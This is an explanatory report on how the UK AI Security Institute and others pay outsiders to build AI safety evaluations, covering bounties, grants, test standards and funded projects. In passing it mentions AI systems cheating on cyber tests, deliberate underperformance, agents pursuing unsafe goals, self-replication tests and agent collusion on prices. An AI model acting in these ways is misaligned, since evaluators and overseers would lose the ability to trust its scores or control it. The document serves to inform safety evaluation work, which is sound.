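# Government grants and bounties for AI safety evaluation research

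## How governments pay outsiders to build AI safety evaluations

An AI safety evaluation is a structured test of what an AI system can do or how it behaves, with a defined scoring method. AI companies run such tests on their own models, and since 2023 several governments have set up institutes that run them too. Some of these governments also pay outsiders, mostly university researchers, non-profits and small companies, to build tests or do the research behind them. In Britain the awards have ranged from a few thousand pounds for a single test to £1 million for a research project.

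The British funder is the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). It began in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and took its present name on 14 February 2025, so documents about the earlier schemes use the old name.

### What a test looks like

One kind of evaluation is the "capture the flag" task, which the AI Security Institute (AISI) uses extensively, according to its *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*. Suppose a test author sets up an isolated computer that runs a website with a known security flaw. The computer also holds a file that only an administrator can open, containing a random string of characters called the flag. The AI system gets a command line and a single instruction to find the flag. It has to notice the flaw, work out how to exploit it, and use the access it gains to open the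 file. A program then compares the string the system submits with the flag and records a pass or a fail, so scoring needs no human judgement. If the system passes four runs out of ten, it scores 40% on the task.

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a system can do something harmful, or has the skills that the harmful act requires. The AI Security Institute included these prerequisite skills in its definition when it advertised its evaluation bounty in November 2024. They matter because nobody can safely test the worst acts directly. An evaluator has to choose a harmless substitute task and then show, usually with help from experts in the field, that success on it is relevant to the danger.

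Even a pass-or-fail score can mislead. In July 2026 the AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations, as summarised in its *Updates on AISI's work*. A system that finds the flag in a file the task's author forgot to delete passes without showing the skill being tested, and someone has to check the record of the run to discover this.

Many questions are open-ended. For these, an expert writes a rubric listing what a full answer must contain, a language model marks the answers against it, and the AI Security Institute (AISI) calibrates those marks using scores from human experts. Other tests measure a model's willingness to help with harmful requests more than its skill. AISI's *Our Research Agenda* describes one in which AISI and other government bodies wrote requests for help with crimes such as embezzlement, ran them on a variety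 of models, and used a language model to sort the replies into "substantial", "unsubstantial" and "refusal". A high share of substantial replies suggests weak refusal training but doesn't show whether the advice would work.

A language model on its own only produces text. To attack the computer in the example, it needs an agent scaffold, the set of tools, prompts and error handling that lets a model carry out a multi-step task. The scaffold passes the model's commands to the machine, feeds the output back, and helps the model recover when a command fails. A tester with a poor scaffold will underestimate the model, so AISI's bounty offered money for scaffolds as well as tests. AISI wanted the scaffolds in the format of Inspect, its open-source software for writing and running evaluations, so they would work with its existing tasks. Learning Inspect is probably also worth an outsider's time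 because governments, companies and academics around the world use AISI's open tools, as its director reported in *Our 2025 year in review* (Beaumont, 2025).

### Why AISI pays outsiders

The AI Security Institute (AISI) has more than 100 technical staff of its own, who had tested over 30 frontier models (the most advanced general-purpose systems of their time) by the end of 2025. Its May 2025 research agenda covers six areas: cyber misuse, dual-use science, criminal misuse, autonomous systems that act without meaningful human oversight, societal resilience, and AI manipulation of people.

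AISI tests some models before their release by agreement with the companies, but it has no legal power to demand them. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) recounts that in September 2026 the White House reportedly asked AI companies to withhold new models from AISI until American agencies had finished their own reviews, and that AISI regained access after 17 days. AISI's access matters to anyone considering building a test for it, because part of the attraction is that AISI can run the test on models the builder could not otherwise reach before launch.

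A government body like AISI buys tests mostly because it needs a great many of them. DSIT (2025) says that a contract running from October 2024 to March 2025 was meant to "massively increase the number of evaluations in our suite". A single risk can require dozens of tasks. To test whether an AI system could copy itself across the internet, AISI split that ability into its component skills and built 50 tasks to cover them. Its cyber suite held more than 80 automated evaluations in May 2025. AISI can't safely judge a model's ability across a whole field from tests in one area, because it has found that performance can vary greatly from one area of cybersecurity to another.

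Tests also become outdated, because a task that once separated strong models from weak ones can become one that every new model passes. In May 2026 AISI reported that the length of the tasks frontier models can complete on their own in its narrow cyber suite had been doubling every few months. Demand for tests may also grow. On 30 November 2026 the Prime Minister offered AISI's expertise in independent evaluation to AI companies and opened its capabilities to other countries, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026).

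Outsiders can also supply knowledge that a team of machine-learning engineers is unlikely to have. The AI Safety Institute's *Systemic AI Safety Fast Grants* argued that the risks from AI depend on the systems and infrastructure around the models as well as on the models themselves. People who run hospital systems or power grids know how those systems fail. But open competitions can't reach all the expertise AISI needs. Detailed risk modelling often requires highly sensitive information about how an attacker would proceed, and AISI leaves the details of its dual-use science work out of its published agenda. Its bounty asked only for evaluations of autonomous systems.

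AISI also wants more people doing this work, whether or not it uses what they build. It argued in 2024 that the science benefits when more parties attempt rigorous evaluations from different angles, and Beaumont has written that no single organisation can solve AI security. This is plausible, though paying people who would have done the same work anyway doesn't add anyone to the field.

Cavanaugh and Camilleri would like AISI to help British testing firms grow, partly by making Inspect a standard tool that lowers costs for new entrants, but they cite becoming a research funder as something it should avoid. They call its technical staff its most critical asset and warn against overstretching them. The concern has some basis, since AISI promised that a member of its technical staff would review every bounty submission, and its researchers help shortlisted Challenge Fund applicants refine their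 proposals. This work leaves the same people less time for testing, and how much time it takes depends a good deal on the method of payment.

### Grants, bounties and tenders

A grant pays for a proposed project. The recipient claims eligible costs whether or not the research succeeds, so the funder carries the risk that the idea fails. The applicant specifies the work within the funder's published priorities. The AI Security Institute's *Grants* also asks Challenge Fund applicants for research that would not otherwise happen, a condition funders call additionality.

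Grant recipients still carry a cash-flow risk. AISI normally pays Challenge Fund grants monthly in arrears, after the recipient has spent the money and reported against milestones. A large university can cover its expenses until then, but a three-person non-profit may struggle, and AISI allows one advance payment only in exceptional cases. The institution that did the work usually owns the results, and the government benefits from their publication and from contact with the researchers. Grants suit open questions, such as how to detect a model that deliberately underperforms on a test, where nobody could write down beforehand what a successful result would look like.

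A bounty pays for finished work that meets published criteria, so an entrant who misses them may be paid nothing. *Misalignment Bounty* (Turtayev, Fedorova and colleagues, 2025) describes a non-government competition for clear, reproducible cases of AI agents pursuing unintended or unsafe goals. The competition received 295 submissions and gave awards to nine, about 3%. AISI reduced the risk to entrants in its own bounty by splitting it into two stages. Entrants first submitted a design, and those whose evaluation designs were accepted received £2,000 for computing costs. A successful task then earned the full payment, which AISI expected to be £3,000 to £15,000.

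The organiser of a bounty sets the criteria, and entrants choose what to build within them. Each competition's rules determine who owns the entries. AISI, for instance, said it was interested in "purchasing or licensing" scaffolds. A developer who licenses a scaffold instead of selling it keeps ownership and may be able to license it again.

Bounties work best for small, self-contained pieces of work that a judge can check quickly. They can also bring in people with no track record, because the organiser can judge the work and ignore the CV. Rethink Priorities' *AI Safety Bounties*, which is mainly about bounties for finding faults in AI systems, lists finding talented people as a benefit but expects few new insights. It advises organisers to take particular care over the prize criteria.

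Reviewing bounty submissions can take a lot of staff time. If each of the 295 submissions to the Misalignment Bounty had taken one hour to read, the organisers would have spent about 33 hours reading per award. AISI's pay scale implies that a typical test takes some tens of hours to build. At that success rate, an institute would save little staff time by buying its smaller tests instead of writing them. Rejecting weak ideas at an early design stage reduces the reviewing time and spares entrants wasted work.

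A tender is a competition for a contract to do work the buyer has specified. In a recent tender worth £348,959, DSIT (2026) sought outside partners to develop methods, between January and July 2026, for identifying and monitoring AI risks in critical national infrastructure. The supplier carries the risk of failing to deliver, while the government risks having ordered the wrong thing, which is a serious risk because a test in this field can go out of date within a year. The contract settles who owns the result, and the buyer usually takes ownership or a licence to use the work as it likes.

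Tenders suit needs that the buyer can already describe, especially ongoing ones or ones with a deadline. DSIT has sought a long-term supplier in its *AISI Research and Evals Partner for Cyber and Autonomous Capabilities*, and planned a standing group of several suppliers in its *AI Safety Institute Commercial Framework*. The drawback for newcomers is the paperwork. DSIT ran both the infrastructure contract and the 2024–25 evaluations contract through a dynamic purchasing system, a list of approved suppliers that a firm has to join before it can bid. DSIT marked both contracts as suitable for small businesses, but a lone researcher with one good idea for a test is unlikely to get funding this way.

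AISI has used two of these methods at once for much the same need, as its contract for outside evaluations covered almost the same months as the bounty. Grants and contracts can also be confused because both can appear on the government's website for contract tenders. DSIT (2025) listed the Challenge Fund there, with "GRANT" as the type of procedure. It is worth checking which one a notice describes before writing a bid.

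### The UK schemes

Apart from tenders, the AI Security Institute (AISI) has run four schemes that pay outsiders. It opened the Systemic AI Safety Grants in October 2024, for work on protecting the institutions and infrastructure where organisations deploy AI, and opened its bounty three weeks later. The Challenge Fund, for a wider range of AI security research, and the Alignment Project, for research on making AI systems act as people intend, had both opened by the end of July 2025. As of December 2026, all four are closed to applicants.

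| Scheme | Launched | Size of award | Total budget | Status |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Systemic AI Safety Grants | 15 October 2024 | Up to £200,000 | About £4 million | Closed; 20 projects funded |
| Evaluation bounty | 5 November 2024 | £3,000–£15,000 per successful task, more for exceptional work | No total in the call for entries | Closed; last date for finished work was 15 March 2025 |
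| Challenge Fund | 5 March 2025 | £50,000–£200,000 | £5 million | Closed on 1 August 2025 |
| Alignment Project | 30 July 2025 | £50,000–£1 million | Over £27 million in the first round | Closed; over 60 projects funded |

Some of these totals are more reliable than others. The UK government announced the Challenge Fund as a £5 million programme. *UK AI Security Institute Awards £4M Across 20 Systemic Safety Projects* (Cummings, 2026), published on a grants-listing site, puts the systemic grants at approximately £4 million. That is what 20 grants of the maximum size would total, so the sum paid may be lower. The Alignment Project's £27 million includes money from other governments, philanthropists and AI companies as well as British public money.

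The AI Security Institute (AISI) says in *The Alignment Project* that a similar programme is unlikely in 2026, but it expects further academic grant programmes. Applicants may have little time to respond when one opens. The first round of the Alignment Project took applications for six weeks, according to the dates in AISI's *How to apply*. In HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026), the government promised AISI an additional £120 million for testing, research and technical standards, but it is still unclear how much of that will go to outsiders.

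## Building an evaluation for the UK bounty

The AI Security Institute (AISI) opened its November 2024 bounty to individuals as well as organisations. It mainly wanted evaluations of autonomous agents, such as tests of a model's ability to copy itself across the internet, which could make the model harder to oversee or control.

AISI also wanted agent scaffolds that make models better at planning, coding and carrying out tasks. It listed existing scaffolds for people to rebuild in Inspect and accepted new ideas. People had to submit each scaffold as an Inspect "solver", the component that takes a question, calls the model, runs any tools and returns an answer.

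### The design stage

Applicants first filled in a form with a design for an evaluation or a proposal for a scaffold, and didn't have to write any code at that stage. AISI set the deadline at 30 November, 25 days after the launch, then moved it to 14 December because more people were interested than it had expected. In the first week it held two question sessions about its methods and about Inspect, and later posted the recordings. It also offered to put applicants in touch with others who had similar ideas.

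Even so, a newcomer could easily spend the time on the wrong thing. The blog post *Getting started with model evaluations* was written at the time by someone who heard of the bounty two days before the deadline, while taking an AI safety course. The blogger had little experience of Inspect, so began by installing it and running its introductory example. This worked until the example hit a GPT-4 usage limit after 100 questions, and the blogger cut the number to five. The example also called the model more often than expected, because it asked the model to criticise and rewrite each answer.

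By then the blogger was more comfortable with the software but less sure what a good evaluation looked like. The blogger realised only after returning to the bounty page that the first stage called for an idea, not a program. The blogger considered testing whether an attacker could trick a model that writes database queries into running unauthorised ones, but other developers already offered tools for this. The blogger also wondered whether a few prompts that broke the model would be enough. They probably wouldn't have been, because such prompts show that a model is vulnerable to attack, while AISI wanted evaluations of what a model could do on its own over many steps. The post ends with a plan to read more and mentions no submission.

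Other applicants had help in person at Arcadia Impact's *AI Evaluations*, a one-day event in London where participants wrote designs and submitted them to the bounty. Forty-nine people attended. In the morning they heard from Michael Schmatz of AISI and Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the evaluation organisation Apollo Research. They then had four and a half hours to write a design, alone or in small teams. A panel awarded prizes from a pool of £3,400 that evening, but AISI judged the bounty submissions separately.

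Arcadia Impact let non-technical people take part and particularly encouraged those who knew about chip manufacturing, digital forensics, security engineering or consumer finance. Some of these fields fit the topics, which included AI systems acquiring dangerous resources and replicating themselves. For example, somebody who has worked on fraud checks at a bank knows what would stop an AI agent from opening an account.

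AISI set aside 15 December to 19 January to give feedback and decide who would build their designs, though it said it might review early entries sooner. An applicant who heard on the last day had eight weeks until the final deadline of 15 March 2025, and less than four weeks until 15 February, when AISI hoped to have most of the work. Applying early could therefore give a part-time builder much more time. AISI agreed a timeline with each successful applicant and promised feedback during the build.

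### What a finished test had to contain

*Autonomous Systems Evaluation Standard* (Black, Arbeid and colleagues) sets out AISI's rules for a finished evaluation and separates the requirements from the recommendations. To see how the requirements apply, suppose a builder wants to test one part of self-replication. The AI agent starts on one simulated computer and must find the login details for a second, copy a program to it, and start the program there.

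The builder has to write this test in Inspect and lay out the files according to AISI's template, and the code has to pass a set of automated checks. Scoring must also be automatic. For this test, a scoring program could send a request to the second computer and check that the copied program replies correctly. Any new scorer or agent tools that the builder writes need their own tests.

The builder must also show that the task is possible. Black and colleagues ask for an Inspect log in which a leading model or a human completes at least one version of the task. If the evaluation has several categories, they ask for one such log for each. Separately, the builder must run the evaluation on a leading model and check the logs for broken tools or failed connections, which would make the model look weaker than it is.

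Black and colleagues also rule out any test that would prompt the agent to break the law, act unethically or cause danger outside the test itself. Both computers in the example would therefore have to be simulated and cut off from any real network. Where a simulation isn't practical, the standard suggests testing harmless parts of the dangerous ability.

AISI requires some of the paperwork because it takes over maintenance of the tests it accepts. The builder has to supply notes for future developers, a structured description of the test, and a general guide that includes a "canary string", a fixed run of random characters supplied by AISI. If the string later turns up in a model's training data, the test has probably leaked into that data too, and a good score may only show that the model has memorized the answers.

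Black and colleagues recommend, but don't require, that the test be hard enough to remain useful for 12 to 24 months. If the length of task that models can complete doubles every four months, a test has to allow for an eightfold increase to last one year and a 64-fold increase to last two. It also takes more work to prove that a harder task is possible. If no current model can complete it, the builder needs a human to do so, which could take days for a long task.

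The other recommendations mostly concern what a score means. A test should measure one ability, so that a model that can copy the program doesn't fail because it formatted its answer badly. It should use saved copies of websites instead of live ones, which change. Long tasks should have separate tests for each major step. The standard also advises builders to ask an expert how they would do the task, because experts often have their own tools that make it much easier than it looks.

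When the test is ready, the builder invites an AISI reviewer to a private copy of the code. After approval, AISI moves the evaluation into its own private collection. This helps keep the answers out of AI developers' training data, but it may leave the builder with little to show a future employer. Neither the standard nor the call for entries covers who owns an accepted evaluation. AISI put its intellectual property terms in a separate document, along with the judging criteria and payment details. Anyone entering a similar scheme would benefit from reading such terms before starting to build, since they may determine whether the builder can publish the test or sell it again.

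### How a test could go wrong

A reviewer can quickly spot a missing log or a test that needs manual scoring, but takes longer to discover that a test runs perfectly and measures the wrong thing. METR, a non-profit that measures what AI agents can do, probably had the most relevant experience of this problem. It had already been paying outsiders for tasks when the AI Security Institute (AISI) opened its bounty. AISI thanked METR for its "guidance and help" with the bounty but didn't say what that involved.

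Like the UK bounty, METR's scheme separated the design from the build and paid for finished work according to a number of hours, under the first version of its terms, given in *Bounty*. METR called quality assurance its main difficulty in assessing tasks. It worried that an agent could succeed or fail for reasons unrelated to its ability, such as a scoring bug, an ambiguous instruction, a missing file, or a website that blocks automated visitors.

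To catch these problems, METR required someone other than the author to work through the task with only the instructions the agent would get. This person logged their progress about every 30 minutes and noted anything confusing. The author could share the bounty with them, and METR expected the checking to be a substantial part of the total work. AISI had a lighter standard and would accept a run by the author. That takes less work, but authors already know the solution and may not notice that their instructions leave out a step.

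METR's *Desiderata*, a later guide for people building tasks, pairs flawed proposals with better ones. The table below gives some of them.

| Flawed task | Problem | Better task |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Write an interpreter for Python | Models have probably seen Python's own code in training | Write an interpreter for a new and obscure language |
| Use digital forensics to answer a yes-or-no question | The agent can guess | Use digital forensics to find a random 10-character string |
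| Train a classifier and submit its predictions | The agent can make the predictions itself | Train a classifier that the scoring program runs on hidden data |
| Improve the agent's own scaffold | The task is different for each agent | Improve the scaffold of a second agent, the same one every time |
| Exploit a flaw in a live website | It is illegal and unethical | Find and fix a flaw in a website on the test machine |
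| Remove a model's training against helping with crime | The agent will probably refuse | Remove a model's training against discussing maths |

The last pair deals with refusals. If an agent refuses a task, its low score is no evidence of whether it could have done it. The harmless version needs much the same skill, so a low score is better evidence that the agent lacks that skill. METR would still accept a task that provoked refusals if the builder could find no good substitute. It was unlikely to accept any tests of persuasion, because it found them very hard to score objectively.

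Builders could also spoil a test by carelessly leaking it. METR's *Introduction* told them not to post task details on the public web, to keep their files private, and to avoid AI assistants whose developers might train on the conversation. Pasting a half-finished task into a chatbot for coding help could have put the answer into a model's training data.

METR and AISI disagreed about scoring. METR preferred scores between 0 and 1, with partial credit, while Black and colleagues recommend a pass or fail as the main result, with more detailed scores alongside it. In the self-replication example, an agent that found the login details but couldn't start the program would fail on AISI's main score, whereas METR might give it half marks. A pass or fail is easier to use for deciding whether a model has crossed a danger threshold. Partial credit gives earlier warning that a model is getting close,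 though AISI could get some of that warning from its extra scores and from separate tests of each step.

METR and AISI also differed over using language models as markers. METR told builders to avoid it if possible. The AISI standard allows a model to check whether an answer matches a known correct one, but discourages asking a model to rate an answer with a number, because such ratings have known problems with accuracy and bias. An applicant with an open-ended task would therefore have needed to redesign it to have a definite answer.

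### What the work paid

The AI Security Institute (AISI) expected to pay £100 to £200 per hour of development for a successful task. At those rates, the smallest normal payment, £3,000, covers 15 to 30 hours, and the largest, £15,000, covers 75 to 150. Builders of exceptionally good and laborious tasks could get more. AISI said it would base the payment on the development time "required" as well as on the judging criteria, so a builder who spent 100 hours on a 40-hour job probably couldn't count on being paid for all 100.

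METR instead based payment on the time a professional would need to complete the task, regardless of how long the task took to build. In METR's example, a task that would take 10 hours for an engineer paid $100 an hour had a base price of $3,000, three times the cost of the engineer. METR offered a bonus of perhaps 50% if the task covered an important gap, was simple to set up, and was unlikely to be in any model's training data. By late 2024 it was offering a flat $300 per hour of the professional's time, and possibly more for especially valuable tasks.

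METR's method rewards efficient builders, because a task that takes a professional seven hours earns $2,100 whether it took 10 hours to build or 60. The method also encourages builders to propose long tasks. METR originally wanted these, preferably including some that took more than 20 hours, but its later guide set the ideal at six to eight hours. METR explained that an agent might be able to do 95 parts of a 100-part task and still fail because it got stuck early. AISI's method pays properly for a short test that is awkward to build, but somebody has to estimate how many hours the work should have taken.

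People building tasks for METR also knew more before they committed to the work. When METR approved their specification, it told them how much it would pay for the finished task, and its original terms paid $200 for a good specification alone. According to METR's *Specification*, it replied to proposals within a few days. AISI paid nothing for a design alone, and an applicant who submitted one on the December deadline could wait five weeks for an answer. But AISI promised to tell successful applicants as early as possible how likely they were to win the full payment.

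The main financial risk was in building the test. If AISI rejected the finished test, the builder would have only the £2,000 for computing costs and nothing for their time. The call for entries didn't promise the £2,000 to people building scaffolds, although they would have needed to run models many times to show that their scaffolds improved performance.

As a hypothetical example, suppose an applicant spends 10 hours on a design and would need another 60 to build it, for a payment of £9,000. If they have a 50% chance of passing each stage, then half the time they work 10 hours for nothing, a quarter of the time they work 70 hours for nothing, and a quarter of the time they work 70 hours and earn £9,000. On average, they earn about £56 per hour, much less than the advertised £100 to £200. That might still be a good rate for a student, but the three-in-four chance of earning nothing is harder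 to accept for someone who depends on freelance income.

METR, the most obvious other buyer for a rejected test, stopped accepting new submissions to its bounty on 18 November 2024, 13 days after AISI's opened. METR's *Pausing the Bounty* gives no reason, but it says that METR still wanted ideas for tasks and was hiring people to build them under contract. Contracts would let METR choose developers in advance and spend less time checking work it couldn't use, and developers would have less reason to worry about working unpaid.

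METR had paid out over $100,000 in bounties. If all of it went to finished tasks at $300 an hour, it bought about 330 hours of tasks, or 40 to 55 tasks of the length METR considered ideal. The real number could be quite different, because METR also paid for specifications and bonuses, and $100,000 is a minimum.

The odds can be far worse in a competition without a design stage. Palisade Research ran the Misalignment Bounty in August and September 2025 and received 295 submissions. Turtayev and colleagues list nine prizes of $250 to $1,000 each, which total $3,750, or about $13 per submission. The 3% acceptance rate is a poor guide to AISI's, because Palisade's judges wanted striking examples of AI misbehaviour and counted "viral potential" among their criteria.

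AISI's acceptance rate is unknown. Its call for entries gives no figures for applicants, winners or money paid, and searches of the web and research papers found none. The extended deadline and the turnout at Arcadia Impact's event suggest plenty of people were interested, but neither shows how many designs AISI accepted or how many of those became finished tests.

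## The Systemic AI Safety Grants: rules, selection and the 20 winners

The AI Security Institute (AISI) used the Systemic AI Safety Grants to fund year-long research projects on how hospitals, courts, workplaces and other parts of society could cope with AI. Its bounty, by contrast, paid for finished tests of AI models, though some of the winning grant projects tested AI systems too.

Michelle Donelan, then Technology Secretary, announced the scheme at the AI Seoul Summit on 22 May 2024. The UK government's *Tech Secretary unveils £8.5 million research funding set to break new grounds* put the total at up to £8.5 million and mentioned possible further funding for the most promising proposals. Christopher Summerfield, a research director at AISI, was to lead the programme with Shahar Avin, an AI safety researcher on secondment.

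Applications opened nearly five months later, on 15 October. Labour had since come to power and kept the £8.5 million total, according to Computer Weekly's *UK government unveils AI safety research funding details*. The UK government's *Research programme to ensure UK economy uses AI to grow safely* allocates £4 million of this to a first phase of around 20 projects, with up to £200,000 for each. The rest would follow "in due course as further phases are launched". Winners had 12 months to spend the money. AISI also offered computing resources to those who needed them, according to *Systemic AI Safety Grants*, a notice from C2D3, a data science centre at the University of Cambridge.

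The partners changed between the announcement and the launch. Donelan's department had said that the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, would help deliver the scheme. At the October launch, the only partners mentioned were the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC) and Innovate UK, which supports businesses. Both are part of UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the national research funder. A team from the Turing Institute later won one of the grants.

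### What AISI wanted to fund

AISI wanted research on the systems around AI models and excluded work on the models themselves. Its guidance for applicants, *Examples of systemic AI safety projects and focus areas* (2024), uses misinformation as an example. Applicants could propose ways to build people's trust in legitimate content, even while AI output remained unreliable, but could not propose retraining a model to make its output more factual.

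The AI Safety Institute's *Advancing the field of systemic AI safety* makes a similar distinction for hacking. A dangerous-capability evaluation measures how well a model can support a cyber-attack. A systemic project might instead measure how vulnerable a power grid is to such an attack and look for ways to protect it, perhaps using AI.

The scheme was therefore unsuitable for someone who only wanted to build a benchmark for new models. But several topics in the guidance suited people who test AI systems. Its questions included how researchers could test theories about AI agents colluding with each other and monitor agents in real time. It also included a sample problem statement about people relying on AI for medical and legal information. According to the sample, existing benchmarks such as MedQA and LegalBench measure what models can do in those fields, but there was little data on how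 people used the models or how the models tended to behave in real settings. An evaluator could have proposed to collect that data.

The guidance listed ten sectors, including finance, transport, emergency services, and food, water and energy. AISI was mainly interested in risks that might arise within two to five years, and less in highly advanced capabilities that could take much longer to develop.

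### Who could apply

The detailed rules are in the AI Safety Institute's FAQ, *Systemic AI Safety Grants*. The project lead had to work for a UK organisation that could receive UKRI funding, or for a non-academic organisation that could legally receive UK government subsidies and offered a research environment "of international standing". Universities, businesses, charities and government bodies could qualify. Researchers could be at any career stage.

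Individuals without an employer couldn't apply for the grants, although the AI Safety Institute (AISI) let them enter the bounty. When AISI first described the grants in May 2024, it asked only that applicants be "associated with" a host organisation, but by October they had to be employed by one. An independent researcher could still be paid as a subcontractor on a project, because the rules let host organisations hire outside people for specific work. The grant normally covered 80% of the full cost of a subcontract, so the host would have to find £4,000 elsewhere for a £20,000 job.

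Researchers abroad could join as co-leads if a British lead ran the project. International partners could receive up to 30% of the grant, which is £60,000 of a £200,000 award. UKRI paid the British organisation, which had to pass on the money and check that the foreign partner was eligible. If the British lead dropped out, the foreign co-lead couldn't take over. UKRI's policy on international co-leads excluded Innovate UK, so a company hoping to lead an international team would have needed to ask about this before writing its bid.

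Each person could lead one application and co-lead one other, provided the two projects together didn't exceed their full working time. The official notices gave conflicting rules for organisations. The AI Safety Institute's *Systemic Safety Grants*, the entry on the government's grants website, limited applicants to one bid "as the lead organisation", but the longer list of answers set no limit for organisations. The longer list was probably right, since Oxford and King's College London each appear first on more than one winning project.

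### What winners owned and owed

Winners own the intellectual property they create, but they must make "every reasonable effort" to share their findings publicly and must release any software under an open-source licence, unless UKRI agrees otherwise in writing. A business could therefore own a tool it built with the grant, but its competitors would be free to use the code.

This is nearly the opposite of the bounty, where AISI kept accepted tests private. The open-licence rule covers software, so a team worried about its answers leaking into training data might have been able to release its code and ask UKRI for permission to keep some test questions private.

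The reporting duties were substantial for a one-year grant. Winners had to send quarterly progress updates, attend regular meetings and workshops, and write a final report. They also had to tell their project officer about any change in spending greater than 5% of the year's plan, or £10,000 on a full-sized grant. UKRI could suspend the grant if the updates were late or poor.

UKRI ruled out extensions except in exceptional circumstances covered by equality law, and it wouldn't pay for cost overruns. AISI planned to choose the winners in mid-January 2025 and start the grants on 5 February, which left about three weeks to prepare. A professor who still had to advertise for a researcher would probably have lost several months of a 12-month project.

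### How AISI chose the winners

Applicants had six weeks, until 26 November 2024, to submit a proposal with an approximate budget. AISI asked for a detailed budget only from those who passed the first round, which spared most applicants some work. The successful ones were due to hear in mid-December and had until 9 January to send full costs, details of their partners and information for background checks.

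Universities, businesses and non-profits submitted more than 300 applications, according to the AI Security Institute's *Strengthening AI resilience*. Over 150 outside reviewers cut these to a shortlist of 82. UKRI had sought reviewers from academia, industry and charities through an open survey, *Systemic AI Safety Grants Programme* (2024). The reviewers had from 28 November to 5 December to read and score the applications, which UKRI expected to take each of them about three hours.

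If 150 people each spent three hours, they had 450 hours for 300 applications, or an hour and a half per application. If three people read each one, each reading took about half an hour. Half an hour is enough to reject a proposal that is out of scope or badly thought out, but probably not enough to rank 300 proposals reliably when they range from maritime robots to court judgments.

Before the deadline, AISI told applicants that it might use "partial randomisation" to decide who reached the shortlist. Typically, a funder using this method accepts the highest-scoring applications, rejects the lowest-scoring ones, and draws lots among the rest. For example, if reviewers clearly liked 50 applications, clearly disliked 150, and gave middling scores to the other 100, the first 50 would go through and a draw among the middle 100 would fill the remaining 32 places.

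The argument for a draw is that small differences between middling scores often depend on which reviewers read a proposal. A draw treats those applicants equally, and it can help unusual ideas that divide reviewers. But it can also reject a good proposal that a second, more careful reading would have saved.

It is unclear whether AISI used the draw. In its announcement, AISI wrote that reviewers shortlisted the 82 applications, and it didn't mention randomisation. This is some evidence that scores alone decided the shortlist, but a short announcement could easily have left out such a detail. If AISI did draw lots, luck alone separated some applicants who reached the panel from others who didn't, and researchers could compare their later work to see whether reaching the panel made a difference.

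An expert panel chaired by Siân John, the chief technology officer of the cybersecurity company NCC Group, then assessed the shortlist for merit and potential impact. AISI made the final choice, using the panel's recommendations and the programme's aims. The rules allowed AISI to pass over a highly rated proposal to cover a wider range of subjects, but it hasn't published the panel's rankings, so outsiders can't tell whether it did.

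The government expected to confirm the winners by the end of January 2025. AISI announced them under its new name, which it adopted on 14 February, so the announcement seems to have come at least two weeks late.

### The 20 projects

AISI grouped the winners by theme, such as protecting workers, combating misinformation and securing AI infrastructure. Those themes don't show which projects tested AI systems, so the table below sorts the projects by their main work, based on their titles and what AISI and the researchers have written about them. Projects in the "tests" group mainly measure how AI systems behave. Those in the "builds" group mainly make a new AI system or technical tool. Those in the "studies" group research a sector, a workforce, an institution or some other part of society.

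| Main work | Subject | Organisations | Leads |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tests | Safety of AI agents that operate computers | University of Oxford | Adel Bibi, Philip Torr, Adam Mahdi |
| Tests | How agents behave in games | University of Edinburgh | Antonio Valerio Miceli-Barone, Vaishak Belle, Shay B. Cohen |
| Tests | Cooperation within groups of agents | King's College London | Yali Du |
| Tests | Agents in telecoms networks | University of Leeds | Syed A. R. Zaidi, Zeinab Nizami, Maryam Hafeez |
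| Tests | Finding where a photo was taken (PRIV-LOC) | University of Southampton, University College London, Queensland University of Technology | Shoaib Ehsan, Jack Stilgoe, Michael Milford |
| Builds | Keeping data confidential while a model runs (C3Infer) | Imperial College London | Marios Kogias, Hamed Haddadi |
| Builds | Agents that help to check information | University of Oxford, McGill University, Mila | Michael Bronstein, Reihaneh Rabbany, Shenyang Huang |
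| Builds | AI support for hard decisions | University of Oxford | Nick Hawes, Ruth Chang |
| Builds | An AI guide to investment (AEGIS) | University of Edinburgh | Alexander Serb, Themis Prodromakis |
| Studies | Disinformation during security incidents | The Alan Turing Institute | Alexander Babuta, Ardi Janjeva, Sam Stockwell |
| Studies | AI in the public sector | University of Cambridge, Anglia Ruskin University | Brian Sheil, Jennifer Schooling, Maya Indira Ganesh |
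| Studies | Skills for working with AI-controlled machines | King's College London, Seabot Maritime, Frontier Robotics | Caitlin Bentley, Gordon Meadow, David Wavell |
| Studies | Workers' part in AI safety | Queen Mary University of London | Gina Neff |
| Studies | Investigating and learning from AI incidents | University of Nottingham | Carl Macrae |
| Studies | Resilience and accountability (BRA(AI)N) | University of East Anglia, University of Sussex Business School | Farhana Ferdousi Liza, Shoaib Ahmed, Katherine Deane |
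| Studies | Language models in clinical care (CLIO) | Newtons Tree | Haris Shuaib |
| Studies | AI agents in judicial decisions | Ulster University | John Keers, Jun Liu, Niall McCarroll |
| Studies | AI in high-hazard industries (SAFEHAZ) | Health and Safety Executive, Emlyn Square | Martin Thomson, Richard Waine |
| Studies | AI in smart wearable devices (WearAI) | University of Glasgow, University of Edinburgh | Mark McGill, Richard Jones, Tanaya Guha |
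| Studies | Synthetic data in self-driving vehicle development | Coventry University | Qian Lu, Vasile Palade, Huw Davis |

Universities took part in 17 of the 20 projects. The other three went to the Turing Institute, the health technology company Newtons Tree, and the Health and Safety Executive (Britain's workplace safety regulator) with a partner. Only two projects list a foreign institution.

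**Projects that test AI systems.** Bibi's team at Oxford studies agents that can send emails, make bank transactions and book travel on a user's behalf. In the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers help shape new UK strategy for AI resilience*, Bibi describes the work as creating new evaluation methods, finding ways to attack such agents, and moving towards certifying them as safe. A certificate would be a stronger result than a test score because it ought to guarantee something about untested cases, which a score doesn't cover.

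The Edinburgh games project and Du's project at King's College London deal with groups of AI agents. AISI wanted to know whether competition or collusion could emerge without anyone designing it. For example, two shops might each tell an agent to set prices for maximum profit, and the agents might learn to keep prices high together even though neither shop asked for this. Testing each agent alone wouldn't reveal this, which may be why the projects fitted a scheme that excluded work on individual models.

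The Leeds project also concerns cooperation among agents, in telecoms networks. Its place in this group is the least certain, because its title mentions governance and the project may involve as much policy analysis as testing.

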